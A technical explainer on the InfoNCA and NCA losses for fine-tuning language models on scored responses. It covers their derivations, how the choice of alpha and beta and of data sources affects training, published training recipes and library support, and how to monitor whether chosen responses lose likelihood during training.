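This is the NCA theorem. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the policy at this optimum is $\pi^*$. InfoNCA's optimum has the same first term plus an arbitrary $C(x)$, which NCA fixes at $-\log Z(x)$. For the three-response prompt, the implicit rewards of A, B and C must be −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 under NCA, while any three numbers with the same spacing would be optimal under InfoNCA.

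For a dataset with $K$ scored responses per prompt, an average over the set replaces the expectation, and the average of $e^{r_j/\alpha}$ replaces $Z(x)$. The result is the NCA loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_i))+\frac1K\log\sigma(-r_\theta(x,y_i))\Big],$$

where $w_i$ are the same soft labels as in InfoNCA. In the text before this formula, Chen and colleagues give the estimate of $Z(x)$ as the sum of the $e^{r_j/\alpha}$, without dividing by $K$. Anyone who rederives the loss with the sum will get a first term $K$ times too weak. The published formula and code match the average.

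At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 for any $K$. The loss never reaches zero, because even the ideal classifier can't always tell the two sources apart. For the four responses with rewards 9, 7, 6 and 3, the lowest possible loss is 0.95 at α = 1 and 1.30 at α = 3.33.

### Two opposing forces

The first term of the loss pushes each implicit reward up with a strength that depends on the soft label. The second pushes every implicit reward down with the same weight, $1/K$. Their combined gradient for response $i$ is

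$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}}{\partial r_\theta(x,y_i)}=-w_i\,\sigma(-r_\theta(x,y_i))+\frac1K\,\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_i)).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so at the start, when both sigmoids are 0.5, the net upward push on each response is $\tfrac12(w_i-1/K)$. A response rises only if its soft label exceeds $1/K$. InfoNCA's first push is $w_i-1/K$, which is twice as large and in the same direction. Apart from this factor of two, the two losses differ only once the implicit rewards have moved away from zero.

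As an implicit reward rises, the upward force weakens and the downward force grows. They balance when

$$r_\theta(x,y_i)=\log(K w_i).$$

The second derivative, $(w_i+1/K)\,\sigma(r_\theta)\,\sigma(-r_\theta)$, is always positive, so there is only one such resting point. The table gives the resting points for the four-response example. Its fourth column shows how many times more likely each response becomes than under the reference model if β = 1.

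| Reward | Soft label, α = 1 | Resting point, α = 1 | Change in probability, α = 1 | Resting point, α = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.842 | 1.21 | × 3.37 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.114 | −0.79 | × 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.042 | −1.79 | × 0.17 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.002 | −4.79 | × 0.01 | −1.17 |

The highest soft label in a set is at least $1/K$, so the resting point of the best response is never negative. Soft labels are at most 1, so resting points are at most $\log K$, which is 1.39 for four responses. If all the scores are equal, every resting point is zero and NCA leaves the policy unchanged.

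Each term of the loss contains only one implicit reward, so the push on a response doesn't depend on how the policy currently treats the others. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to choose training pairs. For a single term with confidence $p$ in the right answer, the slope has size $1-p$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. The method favors pairs with a large squared slope relative to the curvature, which occurs when the policy confidently misjudges a response. Computing this score takes no backpropagation, but it only approximates NCA's gradient because it omits the downward push on the chosen response. In a pair, the upward and downward pushes on that response balance when $p$ is 2/3, so its full gradient is zero, but the response still adds 0.5 to the score.

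### Pairwise NCA

With two responses and α near zero, the chosen response has a soft label of 1 and the rejected one a soft label of 0. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l),$$

with $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected response.

The chosen response's implicit reward settles at log 2 ≈ 0.69, which with β = 0.1 means its log-probability is 6.9 higher than under the reference model. Above that point, the loss pushes the probability back down, so pairwise NCA limits how far the chosen response's probability can rise as well as keeping it from falling.

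Only the downward force acts on the rejected response, so the loss keeps pushing it down without limit. The force has strength $\tfrac12\sigma(r_l)$, which shrinks as $r_l$ falls, from 0.25 at the start to 0.06 at $r_l = -2$ and 0.003 at $r_l = -5$.

In the first case of the earlier DPO example, the chosen response gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 1. In the second, the chosen response lost 6 and the rejected one lost 9. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss was the same in both cases, but the NCA loss, which starts at 1.39, falls to 1.32 in the first and rises to 1.43 in the second.

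DPO's direct push on the chosen response is also always upward, so if that response becomes less likely, it is because other updates have changed weights it depends on. The two losses differ in how strongly they counter this drop. Suppose the implicit rewards have reached −3 for the chosen response and −8 for the rejected one. DPO pushes the chosen response up with strength 0.007, because the gap between the rewards is already 5, while NCA pushes it up with strength 0.93.

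Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026, *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*) trained speech generators with pairwise NCA and also place the optimum for the chosen response at log 2. They caution that this optimum treats the scores as independent, whereas all responses share one network. The formula therefore pushes the chosen response's score back toward log 2, but only measurements during training can show whether the push is strong enough.

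### Relative and absolute targets

For any set of responses, NCA's resting points also minimize the InfoNCA loss. Each resting point $\log(Kw_i)$ equals $r_i/\alpha$ minus the logarithm of the average $e^{r_j/\alpha}$ in the set, so two resting points differ by the difference in their rewards, divided by α. In the table, the other values for α = 1 are 2, 3 and 6 below the best one, just like the rewards. NCA's solution is the one member of InfoNCA's infinite family of solutions in which $e^{r_\theta}$ averages 1 over the set.

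If all four implicit rewards drop by 2 from their resting points at α = 1, InfoNCA's gradient is still zero, because the differences between the rewards haven't changed. NCA pushes all four responses up, with strengths of 0.50, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.002. InfoNCA can never do this, because its pushes always sum to zero.

Chen and colleagues call InfoNCA relative because it adjusts the differences between log probability ratios, and NCA absolute because it adjusts each ratio itself. But NCA doesn't learn whether a response is good in an absolute sense, since adding ten points to every reward for a prompt leaves the soft labels unchanged. If all four responses are poor, the least poor one still becomes more likely.

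A response's target also depends on the other responses in its set. In a set with rewards 9, 7, 6 and 3, the response with reward 7 has a resting point of −0.79. Replacing the 9 with another 6 would raise that to 0.82. NCA judges each response on its own only in that the policy makes a separate prediction for each. The labels for those predictions still come from comparing rewards within the set.

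### When the binary form recovers the right distribution

Ma and Collins showed by example that binary noise-contrastive estimation can converge to the wrong distribution when the normalizing constant varies from input to input. The multiple-choice form, which they call the ranking form, doesn't have this problem.

Their counterexample has two equally likely inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The model has two adjustable numbers, $\theta_1$ for the combination of $x_1$ and $y_1$, and $\theta_2$ for the other three combinations. The true values are 1 and 3:

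| Input | Score of $y_1$ | Score of $y_2$ | Sum | True probability of $y_1$ | True probability of $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The ranking form depends only on the ratios within each row, 1 to 3 and 1 to 1, and the true values satisfy both. The binary form is fitted to the probabilities themselves, up to one common factor. In that form $\theta_2$ has to stand for 3/4 in one place and 1/2 in two others, so its estimate is the average of the three, 7/12. The estimated odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ for the first input are then 1/4 to 7/12, or 3/7, instead of the true 1/3, and more data doesn't correct the error.

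Ma and Collins found the same weakness in simulations with 100 possible outputs. Without a separate constant for each input, the binary form ended at a KL divergence of 0.19 from the true distribution with 100 inputs and 0.26 with 400. Adding the constants made the method consistent, but the error still grew with the number of inputs because each input added a parameter to estimate. The number of inputs didn't affect the ranking form.

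On real text, the order reversed. Ma and Collins trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. The smallest network reached 104.8 with the binary form, 110.6 with the ranking form and 111.5 with ordinary maximum likelihood. They infer that the networks were flexible enough to keep their normalizing constants nearly equal. When they added a penalty that pushed the constants toward 1, the ranking form improved and overtook the binary form on the two larger networks.

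A language model trained with the exact NCA objective at β = 1 doesn't have this weakness. The scores from the models that Ma and Collins studied can sum to any value, whereas the probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ sum to one for every prompt. The constant is therefore the same for every prompt, and the binary form requires only that the network can represent $\pi^*$, which the ranking form requires too. In the counterexample, dividing each row's scores by their sum before applying the binary loss would restore the correct odds of 1/3.

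Two later works support this reading. Ryu, Shah and Wornell (2024), in *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, prove that the binary form finds the true distribution if some setting of the model's parameters matches it exactly, including its scale. They also study variants in which the scale cancels, so the model needs to match only up to a constant factor. For a model that is always normalized, the two requirements are the same. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to image generators that assign likelihoods to images. The generator itself serves as the classifier that separates real images from those produced by a frozen copy, and with unlimited capacity its optimum is the distribution of the real images.

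### The bias from a small K

The binary form's guarantee holds for any number of noise samples, but it assumes real samples from the source. NCA has none, so it uses the weight $e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$ instead, with $Z(x)$ estimated from only $K$ responses. In InfoNCA, an error in that estimate rescales the loss for the whole set and doesn't change the optimum. In NCA, the error rescales the term that pushes a response up but not the term that pushes it down, which shifts the points where the two balance.

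The optimum can still be worked out when the responses come from $\mu$ and β = 1. A given response $y$ appears in many possible sets, with a different soft label in each. Averaging the two forces over those sets gives $e^{r_\theta(x,y)}=K\,\mathbb{E}[w_i\,|\,y_i=y]$, and multiplying by $\mu$ gives the policy:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x)=\mu(y|x)\;K\;\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\big|\,y_i=y\big].$$

This is the distribution produced by drawing $K$ responses from the reference model and keeping one at random, with the soft labels as probabilities. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this procedure as a way to generate text without fine-tuning. As α approaches zero, it becomes best-of-$K$ sampling, which keeps the response with the highest reward. The target policy for pairwise NCA is therefore to sample two responses from the reference model and keep the better one.

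For the three-response prompt at α = 1, the optima are:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | NCA, K = 2 | NCA, K = 4 | $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

With few responses, NCA stays closer to the reference model than $\pi^*$ does, and no response can become more than $K$ times as likely as under the reference model. InfoNCA would reach the values in the last column with either number of responses.

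According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the KL divergence between $\pi^*$ and this distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and no faster rate is possible in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\alpha)/K$. With four responses and α = 1, this bound is 0.07. Scores from 0 to 10 with α = 1 are equivalent to scores from 0 to 1 with α = 0.1, for which the bound is above 1,300 and too loose to be useful.

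The calculation also assumes the responses are a fair sample from $\mu$. Suppose instead the dataset always contains B and C but never A. The soft labels at α = 1 are 0.27 and 0.73, so B settles at −0.62 and C at 0.38. The trained policy gives B probability 0.16 and C 0.15, which leaves 0.69 for A, the worst response. The average reward falls from 0.50 under the reference model to 0.45.

This happens because NCA compares B with the average of the set instead of the average of everything the reference model would write. B is the worse of the two responses in the data, so NCA lowers its probability, even though B is better than the response the reference model gives most often. The InfoNCA loss is just as low for a policy that writes A 92 percent of the time as for $\pi^*$. On these data, NCA rules out both policies.

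## Preparing a run: responses, scores and settings

A run with either loss needs several responses per prompt, a score for each response, a frozen reference model, and values for α and β. Chen and colleagues' derivations assume that the reference model generated the responses, but their experiments use responses from other models. NCA's derivation also holds exactly only at β = 1, while the experiments mostly use 0.1 or 0.01.

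### Four scored responses per prompt

Scoring $K$ responses takes $K$ judgements, while comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$. Chen and colleagues did not need to collect either kind, because UltraFeedback already included scores.

*UltraFeedback* takes 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, it picks four models at random from a pool of 17, from GPT-4 and Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. To make the 255,864 responses more varied, it also gives each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty.

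GPT-4 then scored all four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written standard for every score. It also read each response separately and wrote a critique with an overall score. Chen and colleagues say their rewards run from 0 to 10. The aspect scores stop at 5, so the rewards are most likely the overall scores.

The two kinds of score aren't equally reliable. The developers trained one reward model on the averaged aspect scores and another on the overall scores, with the same additional data. The two models did about equally well on three sets of human comparisons, but on the fourth, WebGPT, the aspect-score model agreed with the human choice 65.2 percent of the time and the overall-score model 62.0 percent. One explanation they offer is that GPT-4 scores more consistently when it sees all four responses at once. Soft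 labels depend on differences between scores for the same prompt, so inconsistent scoring would distort them. This is a reason to show the grader all the responses to a prompt together when collecting new scores for InfoNCA or NCA.

InfoNCA and NCA can keep responses with tied scores, since equal scores receive equal soft labels. Pairwise methods have to drop tied pairs or pick a winner arbitrarily. *UltraFeedback* lists only 340,025 of the 383,802 pairs in its sets of four responses, probably because the developers left out ties.

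### What a single pair leaves out

The Zephyr team's rule pairs the best response with a random other one. This keeps only one of the six possible comparisons among four responses with different scores, and it includes the worst response only a third of the time.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared this rule with other ways of choosing a pair. They generated new responses to UltraFeedback's prompts with 30 open-weight models and used a language model to score them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the pairs each method chose. The table shows the model's average gain, on a scale from 0 to 1, across four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat. They treat differences below 0.008 as noise.

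| Chosen and rejected response | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Best of four, and one of the other three at random | +0.036 |
| Two at random, with the better one chosen | +0.046 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 |
| Output of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and of a 0.6-billion-parameter one | +0.137 |

Pairing the best response with a random one did slightly worse than choosing both at random. Methods that tended to pair two strong responses did worse still, with gains of 0.016 to 0.023. For DPO, a large difference in quality seems to matter more than a very good chosen response. Pairing the best response with the worst raised scores by 0.289 on the chat benchmark and 0.150 on truthfulness, but lowered instruction-following by 0.016.

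These results are a reason to keep all four responses, because the full set always includes the best and the worst one. But Melikidze and colleagues didn't test InfoNCA or NCA, and the effect depends on the loss. With IPO and SimPO, two other losses for preference pairs, random pairs and the Zephyr team's rule did much better than with DPO, provided the dataset was large.

### Responses the reference model didn't write

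Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback. None of the 17 models in the pool is a Mistral model, so the dataset contains no samples from $\mu$. Let $q(y|x)$ be the actual distribution of the responses, here a mixture of the 17 models.

Replacing $\mu$ with $q$ doesn't change InfoNCA's optimum on the responses that $q$ covers. For any two of them, it is still

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}=\frac{\mu(y_1|x)}{\mu(y_2|x)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)/(\alpha\beta)} .$$

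The reference model appears in this formula because it is part of the implicit reward, regardless of who wrote the responses.

NCA is more sensitive. Its loss estimates $Z(x)$ from the responses in the dataset, so with many responses per prompt the estimate approaches the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ under $q$ instead of under $\mu$. The target for each response becomes

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}-\log Z_q(x),\qquad Z_q(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}\big].$$

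The differences between responses are still right, but every target is off by the same amount, $\log(Z/Z_q)$. The targets are too low if the dataset's responses are better than the reference model's own, and too high if they are worse.

Take the prompt with three possible responses again, with α = β = 1, and suppose that stronger models wrote the data:

| Response | Reward | Reference model $\mu$ | Source of the data $q$ | InfoNCA optimum | NCA optimum |
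|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

InfoNCA reaches $\pi^*$ because $q$ covers all three responses. NCA's targets are all 0.91 too low, so the probabilities of a policy that met them would add up to only 0.40. Probabilities must add up to 1, and assigning the remaining 0.60 to A adds the least loss because A is rare in the data. The trained policy therefore produces A, the worst response, more often than the reference model did.

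In principle, weighting each response by $\mu(y|x)/q(y|x)$ would correct the error. For UltraFeedback, this would require log-probabilities from closed models such as GPT-4 and Bard, and a few very large weights would probably dominate the average. It is simpler to sample the $K$ responses from the reference model and score those. This satisfies the theory's sampling assumption, although a small $K$ still biases NCA.

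### Sampling new responses or using existing ones

Sampling from the model requires extra generation and scoring, and it doesn't always give better results. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, using either the dataset's existing responses or responses sampled from the model itself, called on-policy data. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, picked the winners in both conditions. The table shows length-corrected win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a model.

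| Model | Before training | Existing responses | Model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr before preference training | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3, which had already gone through extensive fine-tuning, gained three times as much from its own responses as from existing ones. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from existing responses as from its own. After a first round on existing responses, however, a second round on its own responses raised Zephyr's score to 33.3, while a second round on existing ones raised it only to 23.8.

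Sun and colleagues explain this pattern with two stages. A model that hasn't yet learned the preferences needs more varied responses than it can generate itself. Later it benefits more from high-quality responses, which it can by then produce itself. This explanation is an interpretation, and Phi-2 fits it only if the model never left the first stage.

The Zephyr result is the most relevant here because Chen and colleagues started from almost the same model. It suggests that UltraFeedback's existing responses were a reasonable choice for their first and only round. But all these runs used DPO, whose optimum on the covered responses doesn't depend on who wrote them. With NCA, using the model's own responses has the additional benefit of removing the error in $Z(x)$.

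A second round usually takes the model from the first round as its new reference. For InfoNCA this adds the exponents. If the first round reaches $\pi_1\propto\mu\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$, the second one aims for

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}\propto\mu\,e^{2r/(\alpha\beta)} .$$

Relative to the original model, two rounds with unchanged settings therefore have the same target as one round with half the temperature.

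### The reward temperature on a ten-point scale

Chen and colleagues tried α at 0.01, 0.1, 0.33, 1 and 3.33 and made 0.01 the default. When rewards are on a scale from 0 to 10, most of these values put almost all the weight on the highest-scored response. For example, with rewards of 9, 7, 6 and 3, the response scored 7 receives 0.2 percent of the weight at α = 0.33 and far less at 0.1 and 0.01. It receives more than one percent only at 1 and 3.33. At the default, its soft label is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero.

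The soft labels are then one-hot, with 1 for the best response and 0 for the others, so InfoNCA treats a set scored 9, 7, 6 and 3 the same as one scored 9, 8, 8 and 8. Any advantage over DPO at this setting can't come from the sizes of the scores.

This conclusion assumes that the training script doesn't rescale the scores first. The loss function that Chen and colleagues published divides the scores by α and passes them directly to the softmax. Even if another part of the script divided the scores by ten, a response one point behind the best would still receive a label of only about 0.00005.

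One-hot labels are risky when the scores are noisy. If GPT-4 scores two responses 8.5 and 8 on one occasion and 8 and 8.5 on another, the default α completely reverses the labels. At α = 1 they change only from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.38 and 0.62. A sensible first value for α is therefore about the size of the score difference that the grader can't judge reliably. For UltraFeedback this is probably closer to 1 than to 0.01. When the score comes from an automatic pass-or-fail check, a small α loses nothing because there are no intermediate grades to preserve.

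### What β does in practice

Chen and colleagues varied β from 0.0003 to 1 in their hyperparameter search on UltraFeedback and found that the results depended more on β than on α. NCA was more robust than InfoNCA to changes in both.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the theory of InfoNCA. At the optimum, only the product of α and β matters, so doubling either should have the same effect. The grid's wider range of β may be part of the explanation. The runs must also end far from their optimum. At the default settings the product is 0.0001, so at the optimum a one-point lead in score would multiply a response's odds by $e^{10{,}000}$, which one pass through the data can't achieve.

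What β controls in practice is how far the log-probabilities move before the gradient fades. In DPO, the weight on a pair falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 when the implicit rewards differ by 3. This requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to change by 3/β:

| β | Change in the gap before the weight falls to about 0.05 | Ratio to $\mu$ at which pairwise NCA's chosen response settles |
|---|---|---|
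| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 300 | about $10^{30}$ |

The gradient also contains β as a factor, but a small β does not slow training much. AdamW, the optimizer Chen and colleagues used, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which largely cancels the factor. With a small β, the push therefore stays nearly constant for most of the run, and the learning rate and number of steps limit how far the policy moves.

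The last column of the table is $2^{1/\beta}$, which follows from pairwise NCA's resting point of log 2. At β = 0.01, the log-probability would have to rise by 69 to reach that point. A 200-token response with a log-probability of −139 can rise that far, but a short answer that starts at −10 can rise by at most 10, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. Training therefore never stops pushing the short answer's log-probability up.

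A small β also breaks NCA's self-normalization condition, which requires $e^{r_\theta}$ to average 1 over responses from the reference model. With the implicit reward used in training, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)}\big]=\sum_y \mu(y|x)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta},$$

which, for any β between 0 and 1, falls below 1 as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. No policy can then meet NCA's targets for all responses at once.

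For the three-response prompt at α = 1, NCA's target for C is an implicit reward of 1.23. With β = 0.1, C's log-probability would have to rise by 12.3, which is impossible because it would give C a probability of about 22,500. With exact data, the best achievable policy is a compromise that gives A a probability of 0.00, B 0.29 and C 0.71. This puts much more probability on C than the intended $\pi^*$ does (0.34), but less than InfoNCA's optimum at the same β (more than 0.999).

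For real prompts the conflict is less visible, because any single long response is so improbable that its probability can easily rise 1,024-fold. The policy can therefore reach the target on the training examples, but it can't generalize this increase to all the responses that resemble them. Responses that become at least 1,024 times as likely can make up at most 1/1,024 of the reference model's output, since otherwise their new probabilities would add up to more than one. Yet if the pairs came from the reference model, about half of its responses would be the better one of their pair.

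A small β can still be a reasonable choice, but the theorems don't predict the result of training at β = 0.1 or 0.01, so choosing β requires testing several values on held-out prompts. Chen and colleagues saw larger differences from changing β than from changing α, so most of the search should go into β, with a few values of α.

### The published training recipes

Chen and colleagues trained on the scored data with QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains a small number of added weights. For UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, they trained all the model's weights.

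| Setting | UltraFeedback | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 64,000 prompts with four scored responses | 220,000 pairs, plus 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback |
| Weights trained | QLoRA adapter of rank 16 | All |
| α | 0.01 | Not needed for pairs |
| β | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.0000005 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |

The learning rate for training all weights is ten times smaller than for training adapters, which is normal because adapters tolerate larger steps. The two values of β were used with different data, learning rates and sets of trainable weights, so they don't show that reasoning tasks need a larger β than chat.

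The batch size on UltraFeedback was 32, so one pass through the data takes about 2,000 steps. The default setup in Chen and colleagues' code repository uses eight Nvidia A40 graphics cards, and the experiments also ran on consumer RTX 4090 cards.

The compute needed for each step grows in proportion to $K$, because the policy has to process every response. InfoNCA's gradient for one response depends on the implicit rewards of all the others, so the simplest implementation keeps all $K$ responses in memory at once. NCA's terms are separate, so a program can process the responses one at a time and add up the gradients, which helps when responses are long or $K$ is large.

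### Training without a reference model

The reference model adds computation. Chen and colleagues tested whether the losses work without it by replacing the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\mu)$ with $\beta\log\pi_\theta$. The table gives the KL divergence from the starting model and the score on MT-bench, a set of chat questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. The starting model scored 6.45.

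| Implicit reward | InfoNCA: MT-bench | InfoNCA: KL | NCA: MT-bench | NCA: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference model | 7.63 | 0.47 | 7.52 | 0.39 |
| Without reference model | 4.65 | 4.39 | 5.82 | 3.32 |
| Without reference model, plus supervised fine-tuning term | 7.15 | 0.26 | 6.88 | 0.09 |

Without the reference model, both losses made the model worse than it was before training and moved it much further from its starting point. For InfoNCA, this is because the optimum is now proportional to $e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$ alone, with no factor that favors fluent text. Two responses with the same score should then have the same probability, even if one is three words long and the other three hundred. At the start of training, the long response is far less likely, so the loss begins with a large error unrelated to quality.

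With this change, the two opposing forces that NCA applies to the best response would balance only where $\beta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero or higher. Since $\beta\log\pi_\theta$ can't exceed zero, the loss keeps pushing the response's probability toward one. This resembles ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best response, which may be why the change hurt NCA less than InfoNCA.

The last row adds a supervised fine-tuning term, which rewards the policy for reproducing good text. The term recovered most of the lost quality and kept the policy closer to its starting point than the reference model did. But the policy still scored about half a point lower, so the term only partly replaces the reference model.

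Dropping the reference model also saves less than it might seem, because the model is frozen and its log-probabilities for the training responses never change. A program can compute them once before training, store one number per response, and remove the model from memory.

### Code and library support

Both losses fit in a few lines. Each input below is a table with one row per prompt and one column per response:

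```python
def loss(policy_logp, ref_logp, scores, alpha, beta, method):
    w = softmax(scores / alpha)             # soft labels, per row
    r = beta * (policy_logp - ref_logp)     # implicit rewards
    if method == "InfoNCA":
        per_prompt = -sum(w * log_softmax(r))
    if method == "NCA":
        per_prompt = -sum(w * log_sigmoid(r)) - mean(log_sigmoid(-r))
    return average(per_prompt)
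```

The log-probabilities are sums over the response tokens, excluding the prompt. Averaging instead would make the implicit reward of a 200-token response 200 times smaller, so the published values of β would no longer apply.

The first loss value should be $\ln K$ for InfoNCA and $2\ln 2$ for NCA. A different value usually means that the wrong reference model is loaded or that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is still active. With four responses ($K=4$), both losses start at 1.39, so you can't tell from the first value whether the program is using the wrong loss.

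TRL, an open-source library for fine-tuning language models, has included pairwise NCA since May 2024, so users with preference pairs don't need to write the loss themselves. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents it as the option `nca_pair`. The trainer takes a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and uses the starting model as the reference if the user doesn't supply another. It can also compute the reference log-probabilities in advance and combine `nca_pair` with a supervised fine-tuning loss.

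The option doesn't accept scores, a value for α, or more than two responses. The trainer doesn't offer InfoNCA under that name, but its default loss is DPO, which is InfoNCA for a single pair without scores. To use graded scores or more than two responses, developers have to add the loss themselves or start from Chen and colleagues' repository, which has separate scripts for scored data and for pairs.

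Hugging Face's *Paper Index* recommends β = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.000005 and a batch size of 32 per device for reproducing the paper. These numbers come from the QLoRA runs on UltraFeedback, and the learning rate is ten times what Chen and colleagues used for training all weights. Their batch size of 32 was the total across all devices, so a machine with eight graphics cards should use four examples per card. The trainer's defaults are β = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.000001 and three passes through the data, which together match neither published recipe.

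## Checking whether good responses lose probability during training

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* for when the loss falls during training but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends up lower than it started. This is common under DPO. Chen and colleagues designed NCA to prevent it, but NCA's loss can't guarantee that, so developers still need to monitor each run.

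### Which numbers to log

Displacement can be detected by tracking the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, which starts at zero and turns negative when displacement occurs. TRL logs it as `rewards/chosen`, along with `rewards/rejected`, `rewards/margins`, `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected`. The loss, the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and the share of correctly ranked pairs can all improve during displacement, so they can't be used to detect it. For sets of scored responses, the equivalent metric is the implicit reward of the highest-scored response in each set.

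Implicit rewards are easier to read than raw log-probabilities, which vary with the length of the responses in each batch. Dividing a change in implicit reward by β gives the change in log-probability. A chosen reward of −0.5 is a drop of 5 in log-probability at β = 0.1, but 50 at β = 0.01. In a 200-token response, a drop of 50 means that the probability of each token has fallen by about 22 percent on average.

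In a single pass through the data, the training script computes each batch's metrics before updating the weights on that batch. The curve therefore shows responses the policy hasn't yet trained on, and any decline comes from updates on other examples. Measuring the same held-out pairs every few hundred steps removes the noise from changing batches. `rewards/rejected` normally falls under any of these losses, so only a fall in the chosen rewards is a warning sign.

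### Three outcomes with the same DPO loss

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that has four possible responses. The training data contain one preference, A over B, and don't include C or D. The table shows three policies that training might produce, with losses calculated at β = 1.

| | A (chosen, reward 10) | B (rejected, reward 3) | C (reward 7) | D (reward 0) | Expected reward | DPO loss | Pairwise NCA loss |
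|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5.85 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Outcome 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 2.65 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| Outcome 2 | 20% | 10% | 65% | 5% | 6.85 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| Outcome 3 | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 7.25 | 0.34 | 1.20 |

In all three outcomes, the odds of A against B are 2.5 times what they were before training. The DPO loss depends only on this factor, so a policy that writes the worst response 65 percent of the time has the same loss as the desired policy in the last row.

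NCA favors the wanted policy. The NCA loss for the first two outcomes is slightly higher than before training (1.393, up from 1.386), so a run that lowers the loss can't end at either of them. But NCA can't distinguish between those two outcomes, because the data contain no information about C and D.

The minima of the two losses differ even more. The DPO loss approaches zero as B's probability approaches zero, regardless of A's, so the expected reward could be almost anywhere between 0 and 10. The NCA loss is lowest when A has 80 percent of the probability and B has none. The remaining 20 percent goes to C and D in unknown proportions, so the expected reward is between 8.0 and 9.4.

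### Reward curves under DPO, KTO and NCA

Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of the chosen responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA, both with preference pairs and with scored responses.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, NCA and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) on Eurus-7B, a reasoning model they built from Mistral 7B. KTO trains on single responses labeled as desirable or undesirable. Under all three losses, the rewards of rejected responses fell and the margins between chosen and rejected rewards grew. The rewards of chosen responses dropped below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under KTO and NCA. Their DPO run on a 70-billion-parameter model failed because the rewards fell toward minus infinity.

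At the end of training, KTO had the highest chosen reward, followed by NCA and then DPO, and the three models' average benchmark scores ranked in the same order. Yuan and colleagues infer that raising the chosen reward is especially useful for reasoning. With only three methods, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

Yuan and Cui also co-wrote the NCA paper. More independent evidence comes from Guo, Li and Chen, who work at Huawei, in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025). They trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback. The chosen rewards rose and then declined steadily under DPO, but stayed positive throughout under NCA, whether it was trained on pairs or scored responses.

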